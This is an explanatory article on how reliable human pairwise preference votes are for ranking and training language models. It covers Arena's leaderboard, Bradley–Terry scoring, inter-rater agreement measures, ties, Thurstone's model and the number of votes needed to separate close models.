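# How reliable human preference judgements are for evaluating highly capable AI

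## How human preferences are collected and turned into a ranking

In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one or calls a tie. This is one of the main ways people evaluate large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The person judging, called the rater, may be a volunteer on a public website, a paid crowd worker or a professional in the subject of the question.

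Developers and researchers use these judgements for three purposes, one of which is to rank models. The best-known ranking is the leaderboard of Arena, a public voting site that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026.

Developers also train models on comparisons. They first build a reward model, an AI system that learns to predict which of two answers a rater will pick, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. These comparisons are expensive to collect. LMSYS (2023), the research group that ran Arena in its early days, cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on human preference data for its Llama 2 models.

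The remaining use is to check automatic graders. An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a human rater. Researchers test one by giving it pairs of answers that people have already judged and counting how often its verdicts match theirs. LMSYS released 3,000 expert-level judgements for such tests, covering answers to MT-bench, a fixed set of test questions. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models with reward models based on its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. A mistake that many raters share can therefore affect the ranking, the next generation of chatbots, and the graders that developers use to check them.

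*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the site, reports that users compare answers instead of scoring each one because it was difficult to set a consistent grading standard across so many people. One rater may give seven out of ten to an answer that another would give nine, and the same rater may mark more harshly after a run of good answers. With comparisons, a harsh rater and a lenient one can still pick the same winner. However, a vote doesn't record how much better the winner was, so a narrow choice between two excellent answers counts for as much as an easy choice between a correct answer and an absurd one. A model can also win every comparison with wrong answers, as long as its opponents' answers are worse.

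### One vote on Arena

Suppose a visitor to Arena wants to know why a loaf of sourdough came out flat. She types the question herself, since Arena doesn't supply questions. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. In *How It Works*, Arena instructs voters to decide "which answer best fits your needs". She may look up facts about fermentation before she votes, but the procedure doesn't require it.

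If neither answer stands out, the user can keep chatting with the same two models before she decides. She then presses one of four buttons, which let her pick either answer, call a tie or reject both as bad. LMArena (2025) publicly released 140,000 conversations from the site, using the same four outcomes.

Visitors see the models' names only after they vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor cast it while the models were anonymous, which keeps a company's reputation from swaying the choice. Votes on models that the visitor selected by name therefore don't affect the leaderboard. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker.

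After a vote, the site draws new models for the next question, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes. In the version that LMArena analysed in 2025, both new models received the previous winning answer as part of the conversation. Later votes in a session therefore depend partly on earlier ones. About 70% of the votes were the first in their session.

In May 2026, Arena also began to count votes from the 10% of ordinary one-model chats that it had been turning into battles between two models, provided the visitor picked A or B. Visitors in these battles favoured the answer on the left, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, and Arena now estimates that advantage and removes it from the scores. The correction cannot recover what individual visitors would have chosen if the answer's position had not influenced them.

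### From votes to scores

Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each AI model receives one number, its score R, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have an even chance of winning a vote. A model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of votes, and one with a 400-point lead would win about 91%, or odds of ten to one. A 10-point lead corresponds to about 51.4% of votes, and it takes several thousand votes to distinguish that from an even split.

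The 400 and the base of 10 are conventions from chess ratings. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with base e instead of 10, and multiplying their coefficients by about 174 converts them to the 400-point scale.

An example with three models and invented votes shows how the scores come about. Each pair meets 150 times, with no ties.

| Pair | Votes | Share for the first model | Share that the fitted scores imply |
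|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 105 to 45 | 70% | 66.7% |
| Y against Z | 105 to 45 | 70% | 66.7% |
| X against Z | 115 to 35 | 76.7% | 80% |

No set of three scores can match all these results. A 70% share corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. If X leads Y by 147 and Y leads Z by 147, then X leads Z by 294 and should win about 84% of their meetings, but it won fewer than 77%. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the whole set of votes most probable. In the Bradley–Terry model, these are the scores at which every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, here 220 for X, 150 for Y and 80 for Z. X ends up about 120 points above Y, and Y about 120 above Z. If Z is set at 1000, Y has 1120 and X has 1241.

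The 1000 was arbitrary, because only differences between scores have meaning. Arena also has to fix one model's score as an anchor. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena held an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and placed all the others relative to it. A score of 1400 is therefore no evidence that a model's answers are right, or even good. A single score per model also can't show how a model does against a particular opponent. If X does unusually badly against Z, perhaps because Z is strong on one kind of question, the fit spreads that result over all three scores.

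Arena's early leaderboards used Elo ratings, a system used in chess, in which each new result moves the two players' ratings up or down. The order of results affects the ratings, and recent results count more. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that a running score never settles on a model's true strength, whereas a score fitted to all votes at once does, provided that a fixed true strength exists. That condition may not hold for Arena, because its visitors, questions and models keep changing.

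The formula handles only wins and losses, so an analyst must decide how to code the other two buttons, "tie" and "both bad". The framework of Chiang and colleagues accepts any value from 0 to 1 for a vote, so a tie can count as half a win for each side. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of Arena votes, a tie counts as 0.5 but "both bad" counts as 0, the same as a loss. "Both bad" is the only button that lets a visitor report on the absolute quality of the answers, and coding it as an ordinary tie discards that information.

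Arena makes further adjustments at this stage, including style control, which estimates and removes the effect of length and formatting. Its policy, given in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is to list a public model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. Arena explains that the rank spread shown beside each model's rank gives the best and worst ranks the model could hold, given the statistical uncertainty in all the scores. That uncertainty comes from the limited number of votes, so if most visitors make the same mistake, more votes narrow the spread around the wrong rank.

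### Arena's business and the paid alternative

Chiang and colleagues reported that Arena had received about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024. In *$100M in eight months*, a letter to users, the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote that by mid-2026 Arena had passed 82 million votes and 700 million conversations and had more than 10 million visitors a month.

Arena is free for visitors. Its revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of how their models fare with Arena's users. By June 2026 the service's annualized revenue was $100 million, although customers pay for what they use and the income is not recurring, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October 2026 investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion,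 up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Arena's customers thus include companies whose models it ranks. Laboratories can also test several variants of an unreleased model on the site at once, under code names, and see the results in private. When it launched the paid service, LMArena promised to evaluate every model by the same method, "with no preferential treatment". Even if it keeps that promise, Arena and the laboratories share a commercial interest, because laboratories quote their Arena rank when they announce a model and Arena's income depends on their continuing to care about it.

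Angelopoulos told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, companies that supply human judgements to AI developers. This kind of paid work includes expert comparison, which is very different from voting on Arena. The organisers of an expert study usually write or select the prompts. They recruit raters for their knowledge, such as doctors for medical questions, and pay them for their time, so raters can spend half an hour on a pair of answers if necessary. The organisers also decide what raters may look up, and can require them to run the code or check the references. Arena visitors bring their own questions, need no qualifications and can vote after a few seconds.

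An Arena visitor knows what they wanted from their own prompt, while an expert who judges a stranger's prompt has to guess. LMArena also argues that unpaid votes are of high quality because voters are genuinely interested, and that its voters include specialists whom labelling firms could not hire. That may be true of many voters, but an interested voter can still lack the knowledge to judge an answer. The baker with the flat loaf asked because she did not know the cause, and after reading two plausible explanations she may still be unable to tell which is right. An expert study can also give the same pair of answers to several raters and check whether they agree. Ordinary Arena votes rarely allow this, because each visitor judges new answers to their own question.

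### Reliability, accuracy and validity

Reliability is how consistently a pair of answers gets the same verdict when the same rater, or another one, judges it again. Accuracy is how often verdicts match the truth about which answer is better, where there is such a truth. Validity is whether a score measures what people take it to measure.

For example, a bathroom scale that reads 73 kilograms every morning for someone who weighs 70 is reliable but inaccurate. Adjusting it to read 70 makes it accurate too. Even then, its reading is not valid as a measure of how fit that person is.

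The validity of a ranking built from pairwise comparisons depends on what its users want to learn from it. On a conference poster about Arena, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Votes are direct evidence of satisfaction, since a visitor who prefers an answer is more satisfied with it at that moment. Angelopoulos makes a larger claim in his letter to users, that their votes allow Arena "to evaluate real-world AI capabilities". This claim holds only if visitors can also recognise the more capable answer.

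## What agreement between raters shows and does not show

Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, so researchers can seldom count how often raters pick the better answer, and they usually measure agreement between raters instead. Some datasets, including most ordinary Arena votes, are unsuitable for this. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compared different groups of raters, could not use the PRISM dataset because no two PRISM participants had judged the same conversation.

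### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. Some of these matches are luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B will agree on about half the pairs, and if they choose at random among A, B and a tie, they will agree on a third. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

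κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The other term, p_e, is the agreement to expect if each rater gave A and B as often as before but spread those verdicts over the pairs at random. Take two raters who judge 100 pairs, with invented numbers:

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
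| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs, so p_o is 0.70. By chance, both would pick A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and both would pick B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is therefore 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing verdicts, and on a rating scale it can treat small differences as less serious than large ones. For all these measures, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers commonly call values between about 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate".

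Kappa can mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether chatbots know when to apply a user's remembered preferences. Each item is a pair of situations, and two annotators judged whether 200 of these pairs were properly controlled comparisons. One annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5% (1 × 0.995).

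On another question, the two annotators accepted 397 and 394 of 400 situations, but kappa was −0.010 because they rejected different ones. The same annotators reached a kappa of 0.985 on a question with roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers, so the near-zero kappa is not a sign of careless work. The sample contained so few situations to reject that it couldn't show whether the annotators would recognise the same bad ones.

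Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this problem because researchers shuffle which answer appears as A, so the two verdicts are about equally common. Chance agreement is then one half, and kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus 1.

The choice of statistic matters more with rating scales. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), the scores of three annotators correlated at 0.17 to 0.18, which the researchers first reported as "low but positive agreement". Krippendorff's alpha for the same scores was 0.014, no better than chance. Correlation ignores differences in how strictly the annotators scored, and their averages were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35.

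### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has a truly better answer, that two raters each find it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives the accuracy that a given level of agreement implies:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two raters agree 71.4% of the time, each is right about 83% of the time (p ≈ 0.83). A majority of three such raters is right when all three or exactly two of them are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%.

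| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% | 73% |
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 71.4% | 83% | 92% |
| 81% | 89% | 97% |

Raters who often disagree can still produce good labels together if they do better than chance. A researcher has to assume that they do, because the equation gives the same 71.4% agreement for raters who are right only 17% of the time.

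The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. Two raters who always pick the longer answer will agree on every pair, giving a kappa of 1. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, each rater is right 60% of the time, and so is a majority vote among any number of such raters. Real raters are less extreme, but many lean towards longer answers.

LLM judges can also agree with themselves or each other and still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-bench and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts when they judged the pairs again, with reliability above 0.95. But they favoured one position, by about 69% to 31% for Qwen and 62% to 38% for Gemini, when an unbiased judge would have split its choices evenly. Adding judges doesn't help much if they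 share their errors. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a majority vote of eight LLM judges matched human verdicts only about half the time on answers that contained advertising. A single small model trained on human preferences did better.

Raters' errors can also fall on the same pairs without any shared bias, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose that everyone can see which answer is better on 42.8% of pairs, and that everyone guesses on the other 57.2%. Two raters agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, which again comes to 71.4%. But each rater is now right only 71.4% of the time, instead of 83%. A majority vote of three raters is no more accurate, because it is still right on only half of the hard pairs.

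Without assumptions about how errors arise, agreement sets only loose limits on accuracy. Whenever two raters pick different answers, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 28.6% of pairs, their average accuracy can't exceed 85.7%, but it could be as low as 14.3%. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proved a slightly tighter upper limit. If one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right, the average accuracy of a large group is at most the square root of its agreement rate, which is 84.5% when raters agree on 71.4% of pairs. Low agreement is therefore good evidence that raters make many mistakes, but high agreement is only weak evidence that they make few.

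### Three experts on 5,651 pairs of reports

The figure of 71.4% comes from Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare deep-research reports, which are long documents that an AI system writes after searching the web. At least three of them judged each of the 5,651 pairs of reports. They read both reports in full and chose one, with no ties allowed. The researchers encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair.

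Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, but this adds nothing to the raw agreement of 0.714, because it is exactly 2 × 0.714 − 1. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs. By topic, kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503, or about 75% raw agreement) and lowest for the arts (0.348, or about 67%). Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to legal claims being easier to verify, which is plausible, but the law reports may also have differed more from one another in quality.

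The study's design affected these numbers. People and an automatic checker first removed reports with obvious errors, and only the two best reports for each question went to the experts. This made the choices harder and probably lowered agreement. The researchers raised agreement by requiring experts to match their own verdicts on at least 80% of practice pairs before starting, and by telling them how to weigh a report that was better in one respect and worse in another. Relevance to the question came first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. Such training makes verdicts more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only if the researchers' verdicts and priorities were right.

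### Whether agreement is a ceiling

Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on these votes. Their own model writes scoring criteria for each question, and a judge applying those criteria picked the experts' preferred report 65.7% of the time. They conclude that their model has closed most of the gap to that bound, and that the remaining errors come largely from truly ambiguous pairs.

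The two percentages measure different things. The 71.4% is agreement between two individual experts, while the 65.7% is agreement with the majority of three. A model that always gave the majority verdict would score 100% on the second measure. It would also match individual experts about 86% of the time, because it would agree with all three on unanimous pairs and with two of the three on the rest.

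How closely a model could match the experts' majority vote depends on why the experts disagreed. If their errors were independent, a model that always recognised the better report would match the majority on 92% of pairs, and a model at 65.7% could still improve a lot. If the experts were guessing on 57% of pairs, no model could predict those guesses, and 71.4% would be the limit. The study's figures fit both explanations. The share of unanimous pairs can't distinguish them because, with three voters and two options, it follows directly from the pairwise agreement. Having ten experts judge each pair could show which explanation is right. Independent errors would produce splits of around eight to two on most pairs, while guessing on some pairs would produce many unanimous votes and many near five to five.

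In other settings, models have exceeded the agreement between raters. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who labelled items with some randomness, and trained a model on their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16, but the model agreed with them at about 0.35. It had learned which label each item was more likely to receive and always gave that one, whereas the annotators sometimes gave the other. When the annotators relied heavily on information that the model lacked, it agreed with them less than they agreed with each other. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that outperformed their annotators' agreement.

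A judge can agree with individual raters more often than they agree with each other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the study that produced the MT-bench judgements, gives a small example. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. The study therefore uses agreement between individuals and the majority as the upper limit. On MT-bench this was 90% without ties, while two individuals agreed 81% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with individuals 85% of the time. The 90% figure is raised by counting each person's own vote in the majority.

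However, a model that matches the majority more often than two people agree with each other is not necessarily a better judge than a person. A majority verdict is less noisy than a single one, so people also match it more often than they match each other. A fair test sets aside one person and compares both that person and the model with the remaining raters. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) applied this test to judgements of which of two arguments was more persuasive. People agreed with each other only 56% of the time, while a model matched the majority 72% of the time. The model did at least as well as the person left out in 84% of comparisons, so its advantage held up. But on three software-engineering benchmarks, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that the best LLM judges scored below the person left out.

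All these tests measure how well a model predicts people's judgements, so a model scores higher when it repeats a mistake most raters make than when it gets the answer right.

### Ties

Many disagreements between raters are about whether either answer is better, not which one. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, asked six colleagues to judge the same 120 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. After they excluded one rater who agreed less with the others, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47. In 63% of the disagreements between two of the remaining raters, one had called a tie and the other had chosen an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68, or roughly 84% raw agreement.

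In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one rater never called a tie and another called one on about a quarter of pairs. Casu and colleagues did not ask their raters why they called ties, but people seem to differ in how small a difference must be before they call it a tie. Two people can then see the same small difference between two answers and give different verdicts.

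Researchers measuring agreement between raters have to decide how to count ties, and their choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. They pick the same side on 50 and opposite sides on 10, both call a tie on 10, and only one calls a tie on 30. Their agreement is 60% if a tie counts as a third option, but about 83% if every pair that either rater called a tie is excluded.

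| How ties count | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A tie matches only another tie | 60% |
| A tie against a side earns half credit | 75% |
| Pairs with any tie are left out | 83% |

Leaving out ties gives the highest agreement figure partly because it removes the pairs that are hardest to judge. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Arena were most common between the most closely matched models. Among pairs where neither model won more than about 60% of the non-tied votes, the median share of ties was 21%.

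Lv and colleagues did not allow ties. This keeps the hard pairs in the data but forces raters to choose even when they see no difference. If two raters see no difference in any pair and choose at random, about half of their verdicts will match, even though they agree about every pair.

### Why figures from different studies do not compare

The best-known figure for agreement between raters in this field is the 81% from MT-bench in 2023, which excludes ties. The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, who judged answers from six models. With ties included, agreement on the first question of each conversation was 63%. Part of this drop is because chance agreement is 33% with three options and 50% with two. But agreement also falls as a share of the possible improvement over chance, from about 0.62 to 0.45. Many of the pairs were also easy to judge by today's standards, because they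 compared GPT-4 with much weaker models such as LLaMA-13B.

A comparison within one study can also mislead when its figures treat ties differently. Norman and colleagues warn that "85% agreement" between an LLM judge and people on MT-bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to correcting for chance. But with two equally common verdicts, that correction would only reduce 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because their kappa includes ties and their 85% figure leaves them out.

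Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared six systems, several of them similar in quality. When the researchers kept only a strong, a middling and a weak one, agreement among the same raters rose substantially.

Some published agreement figures do not compare two people's choices. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), three experts scored each report, and the researchers treated the report with the higher average score as the preferred one. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) reported 69.8% agreement between raters, but the researchers no longer have the records needed to reconstruct how they treated ties. In a new check with ties allowed, two raters agreed on 13 of 20 pairs, or 65%.

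Agreement among Lv's experts was 71.4%, almost the same as the 71% in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and far above the 55% in ScholarQA-CS2, a test of answers to research questions. We can't tell from these figures which raters were better at recognising a good answer, because the studies also differed in their tasks, models and procedures.

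## Answers that are close in quality

Raters make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled how often such mistakes happen. His examples included lifted weights, handwriting specimens and children's drawings, but the model applies to any choice of the better of two things.

### Thurstone's model

Thurstone started from the observation that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions won't always prefer the same one. In the simplest version of his model, the quality that a rater perceives in an answer is its true quality plus random noise, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the other, the perceived difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2.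 The rater then picks the better answer with probability

P = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

Here Δ is the gap in true quality, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 50% at 0 and about 84% at 1. The Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's scores has the same structure, with a curve of almost the same shape in place of Φ. Some invented cases show how the gap and the noise work together:

| Pair of answers | Gap Δ | Noise σ | Chance of picking the better one |
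|---|---|---|---|
| One clearly better, both easy to judge | 2 | 1 | 92% |
| Close in quality, both easy to judge | 0.2 | 1 | 56% |
| Close in quality, rater checks every line | 0.2 | 0.2 | 76% |
| One clearly better, but its advantage lies deep in a long technical text | 2 | 10 | 56% |

A rater's accuracy depends only on the ratio of the quality gap to the noise, so a rater does no better on the last pair than on the second, although the gap is ten times as large.

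The gap depends on the question as well as the models. A strong model and a weak one may both answer an easy question perfectly, which makes Δ zero, but differ widely on a hard one. The noise grows when answers are long or technical, and when the rater is tired, hurried or unfamiliar with the subject.

People who judge the same things also differ in how well they tell close options apart. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew which choice was right. The most sensitive participant responded about six times as strongly as the least sensitive one to a given difference in closeness. At the smallest difference, Xing's fitted curves imply that the most sensitive participant was right about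 94% of the time and the least sensitive about 61%. Judging chatbot answers is a very different task, and raters could differ more or less on it.

In this model, an answer's "true quality" means only how good it most often appears to the people judging it, because that is how Thurstone defined an item's value. If nearly everyone overrates confident answers, confidence raises an answer's value in the model instead of counting as an error. The formula therefore gives a rater's accuracy only if raters' mistakes are random and cancel out on average.

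### How many votes a small lead needs

When two answers are close in quality, a single vote is little better than a coin toss, but many votes together can show which model people prefer. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Wilson Lee measures the strength of a preference by its margin, δ = p − ½, where p is the chance that a rater prefers one model's answer to the other's. A model that wins 56% of votes has a margin of 0.06.

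The number of votes needed to detect a margin follows from ordinary sampling theory. With n votes, the observed share of wins varies around p with a standard error of about 1/(2√n). By the usual 5% standard, researchers accept a difference as real if the observed share lies at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. If they want to pass that test in 90% of studies, the true margin must be another 1.28 standard errors larger, or 3.24 in total:

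δ = 3.24 / (2√n), which gives n = 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

| Lead on Arena's scale | Share of votes | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | 134 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 515 |
| 42 points | 56.0% | 731 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 3,180 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 12,700 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | 50,800 |

Halving the margin between two answers quadruples the number of votes needed. For close pairs, the margin is proportional to Δ/σ, the gap in quality divided by the noise, so doubling the noise has the same effect as halving the gap. Xing proves that no method of analysing the votes can avoid this.

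Lee gives the example of a researcher who sees one model win 56% of 50 trial votes and calculates that confirming the advantage would take about 731 votes. A typical pair of models on Arena had no more than 500. A study with 100 votes would miss a real 56% advantage almost four times out of five, so finding no difference is very weak evidence that the models are equal. Even 4,600 votes would detect a 10-point rating lead only half the time.

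These numbers are counts of direct votes between two models. Arena can use fewer direct votes because it also uses each model's results against other opponents, but this works only if the Bradley–Terry model describes those results well.

In other respects the calculation underestimates how many votes are needed. It leaves out ties, and in one of Lee's checks, counting a tie as half a vote for each model raised the number of votes needed for the closer pairs by about 60%. It also assumes that votes are independent. Detecting a 5-point margin takes about 1,050 independent votes, but no number of votes is enough if every vote has a correlation of 0.001 with every other. A correlation of that size would arise if the crowd as a whole leaned towards one model or the other by around 1.6 percentage points for reasons unrelated to quality, such as which website had sent visitors to Arena that week.

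Lee found almost no correlation between votes on the same prompt. However, nearly every prompt on Arena had received only one vote for a given pair of models, so this check was based on little data. It also could not have detected a bias that all the voters shared.

### How common near-ties are

Lee calls a pair of models a near-tie if the preferred model's share of votes is at most 10 percentage points above 50%. On Arena's scale, this covers leads of up to about 70 points. Of 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 votes each, excluding ties, 6 (17.6%) were near-ties. Their median margin above 50% was 7.2 percentage points, which takes about 500 votes to detect. The median for all 34 pairs was 32 percentage points, which takes only 26 votes.

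Near-ties were more common on BigCodeArena, where people compare programs written by two models: 27 of 66 model pairs (41%) were near-ties, compared with 17.6% on Arena. This was even though raters could run the programs and see whether they worked. Working code can still differ in ways that people value differently, such as readability. But Lee included pairs with as few as 10 votes, which gives the observed share a standard error of about 16 points. Many pairs could have landed on the wrong side of the 10-point line by chance, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

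Lee attributes the large margins among the 34 Arena pairs to a selection effect, in which pairs with a clear difference tended to attract more votes and so were more likely to reach 200. If that is right, 17.6% understates how common near-ties are among all pairs. Margins after the first 50 votes closely matched the final ones (a rank correlation of 0.93), which suggests that close pairs stay close as votes accumulate, but this check also covered only pairs that eventually reached 200 votes. In any case, people who consult a leaderboard mostly want to compare adjacent models, which are much closer than a typical pair.

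### Whether the choice of prompts helps

A researcher who can't collect thousands of votes could get more information from fewer by concentrating on the types of question where the models differ most. The information in a vote grows with the square of the margin between the models, so one vote on a type of question where the margin is 20 points gives about as much information as four where it is 10. The researcher could first collect a few votes on each type to find where the margin is largest, then collect the rest there.

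Lee proves that this seldom helps if the difference between the models is spread evenly over many types of question. In that case, drawing questions in proportion to how often they occur is as good as any other scheme, up to a constant factor, and the votes used for screening are wasted. When Lee replayed existing Arena votes as if a researcher had chosen them in two stages, the chance of detecting a difference did not rise on average, and for some pairs of models it fell. On MT-bench, which has 80 questions, the chance rose from 6.7% to 8.1% on average, with most of the gain in a few pairs. The method also changes what the study measures, because the model that wins on the selected questions may not be the one that people prefer overall.

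Replacing users' prompts with a carefully written set may help more. In samples of 50 votes, the typical pair of models was 6.6 standard errors from an even split on MT-bench, compared with 3.9 on Arena. Lee attributes this to curated sets having fewer questions on which either model could win. For the same pairs of models, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-bench.

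That last figure is probably too high. With one vote per prompt, a model's win rate on an Arena prompt is either 0% or 100%, so ordinary disagreement between raters looks like a difference between prompts. MT-bench also used different models and raters from Arena, though its median margin, 28.5 points, was a little smaller than that of the 34 Arena pairs. Curated prompts may well make differences easier to detect, but we can't tell from these data how much of the advantage comes from the prompts. The drawback is that 80 questions can't represent everything people ask a chatbot.

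### Three readings of an even vote

Two answers may not be equally good even if each wins half of thousands of votes. Suppose that raters split evenly over two summaries of a lease. The summaries may be equally good. Or one may omit a clause allowing the landlord to raise the rent, which raters who haven't read the lease can't notice. Or one may be a short paragraph and the other a detailed table, and half the raters want a quick overview while the other half want every clause.

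Xing calls a comparison "hard because close" when the answers are nearly equal and "hard because hidden" when raters fail to notice a large difference. These correspond to the second and fourth rows of the table of invented cases above, which both gave 56%. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a vote equal β × Δ plus a term for habits such as favouring the first answer, where Δ is the difference in quality and β measures how much attention the rater gives to it. Votes depend only on this total, and Xing proves that a larger sample or a more flexible statistical model can't separate its parts, because a small difference that raters see clearly can produce exactly the same votes as a large one that they barely notice.

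The model does not cover raters who want different things. Thurstone thought it safe to pool the judgements of many people only if those people did not form camps that liked or disliked particular features of what they were judging.

Other kinds of data can distinguish these explanations. The same rater can judge the same pair again, with the answers in swapped positions, after enough time to forget the first verdict. Suppose half the raters choose the table nine times out of ten and the other half choose it one time out of ten. Each rater then repeats their own verdict 82% of the time, while two raters picked at random agree only 50% of the time. If everyone is guessing, both figures are 50%. Someone who has read the lease and has enough time can also check both summaries carefully against it.

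| Reason for the even vote | Same rater judges again | Careful check against the lease |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | Verdict often changes | Finds no important difference |
| Raters can't see the difference | Verdict often changes | Finds that one is better |
| Raters want different things | Verdict usually stays the same | Finds that each suits some readers |

A rater who always picks the longer answer will also repeat their verdicts in the first test, so researchers need to ask for reasons or vary the answers' length before concluding that a consistent rater has a considered preference.

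Response times may also help. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Xing calculated that a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still very little for one judgement, and the bars differed in a way everyone could see. A rater who doesn't know that the lease contains a rent clause has no reason to answer faster or slower because of it.

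Ordinary Arena votes include neither repeat judgements nor expert checks, so an even result there is compatible with all three explanations.

### How few votes decide first place

A leaderboard has a first place even when the top models are almost tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how many votes would have to be removed to change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to make the top two models, both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, swap places.

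Checking every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the votes with the largest effect, and recalculated all the scores exactly. Every change of rank they report is therefore real, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the ranking.

In both of the removed votes, a much weaker model beat GPT-4. One visitor, who asked how to make an installable Python package, preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B. The other, a student who wanted ideas for C++ projects, preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B. The Bradley–Terry model gives a strong model a high chance of beating a weak one, so losing to a weak model lowers its score more than losing to an equal would. When the researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it rated GPT-4's clearly better each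 time. In MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article about the work, senior author Tamara Broderick said that the voters may have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention", or may not have known which answer was better.

| Data | Results removed to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
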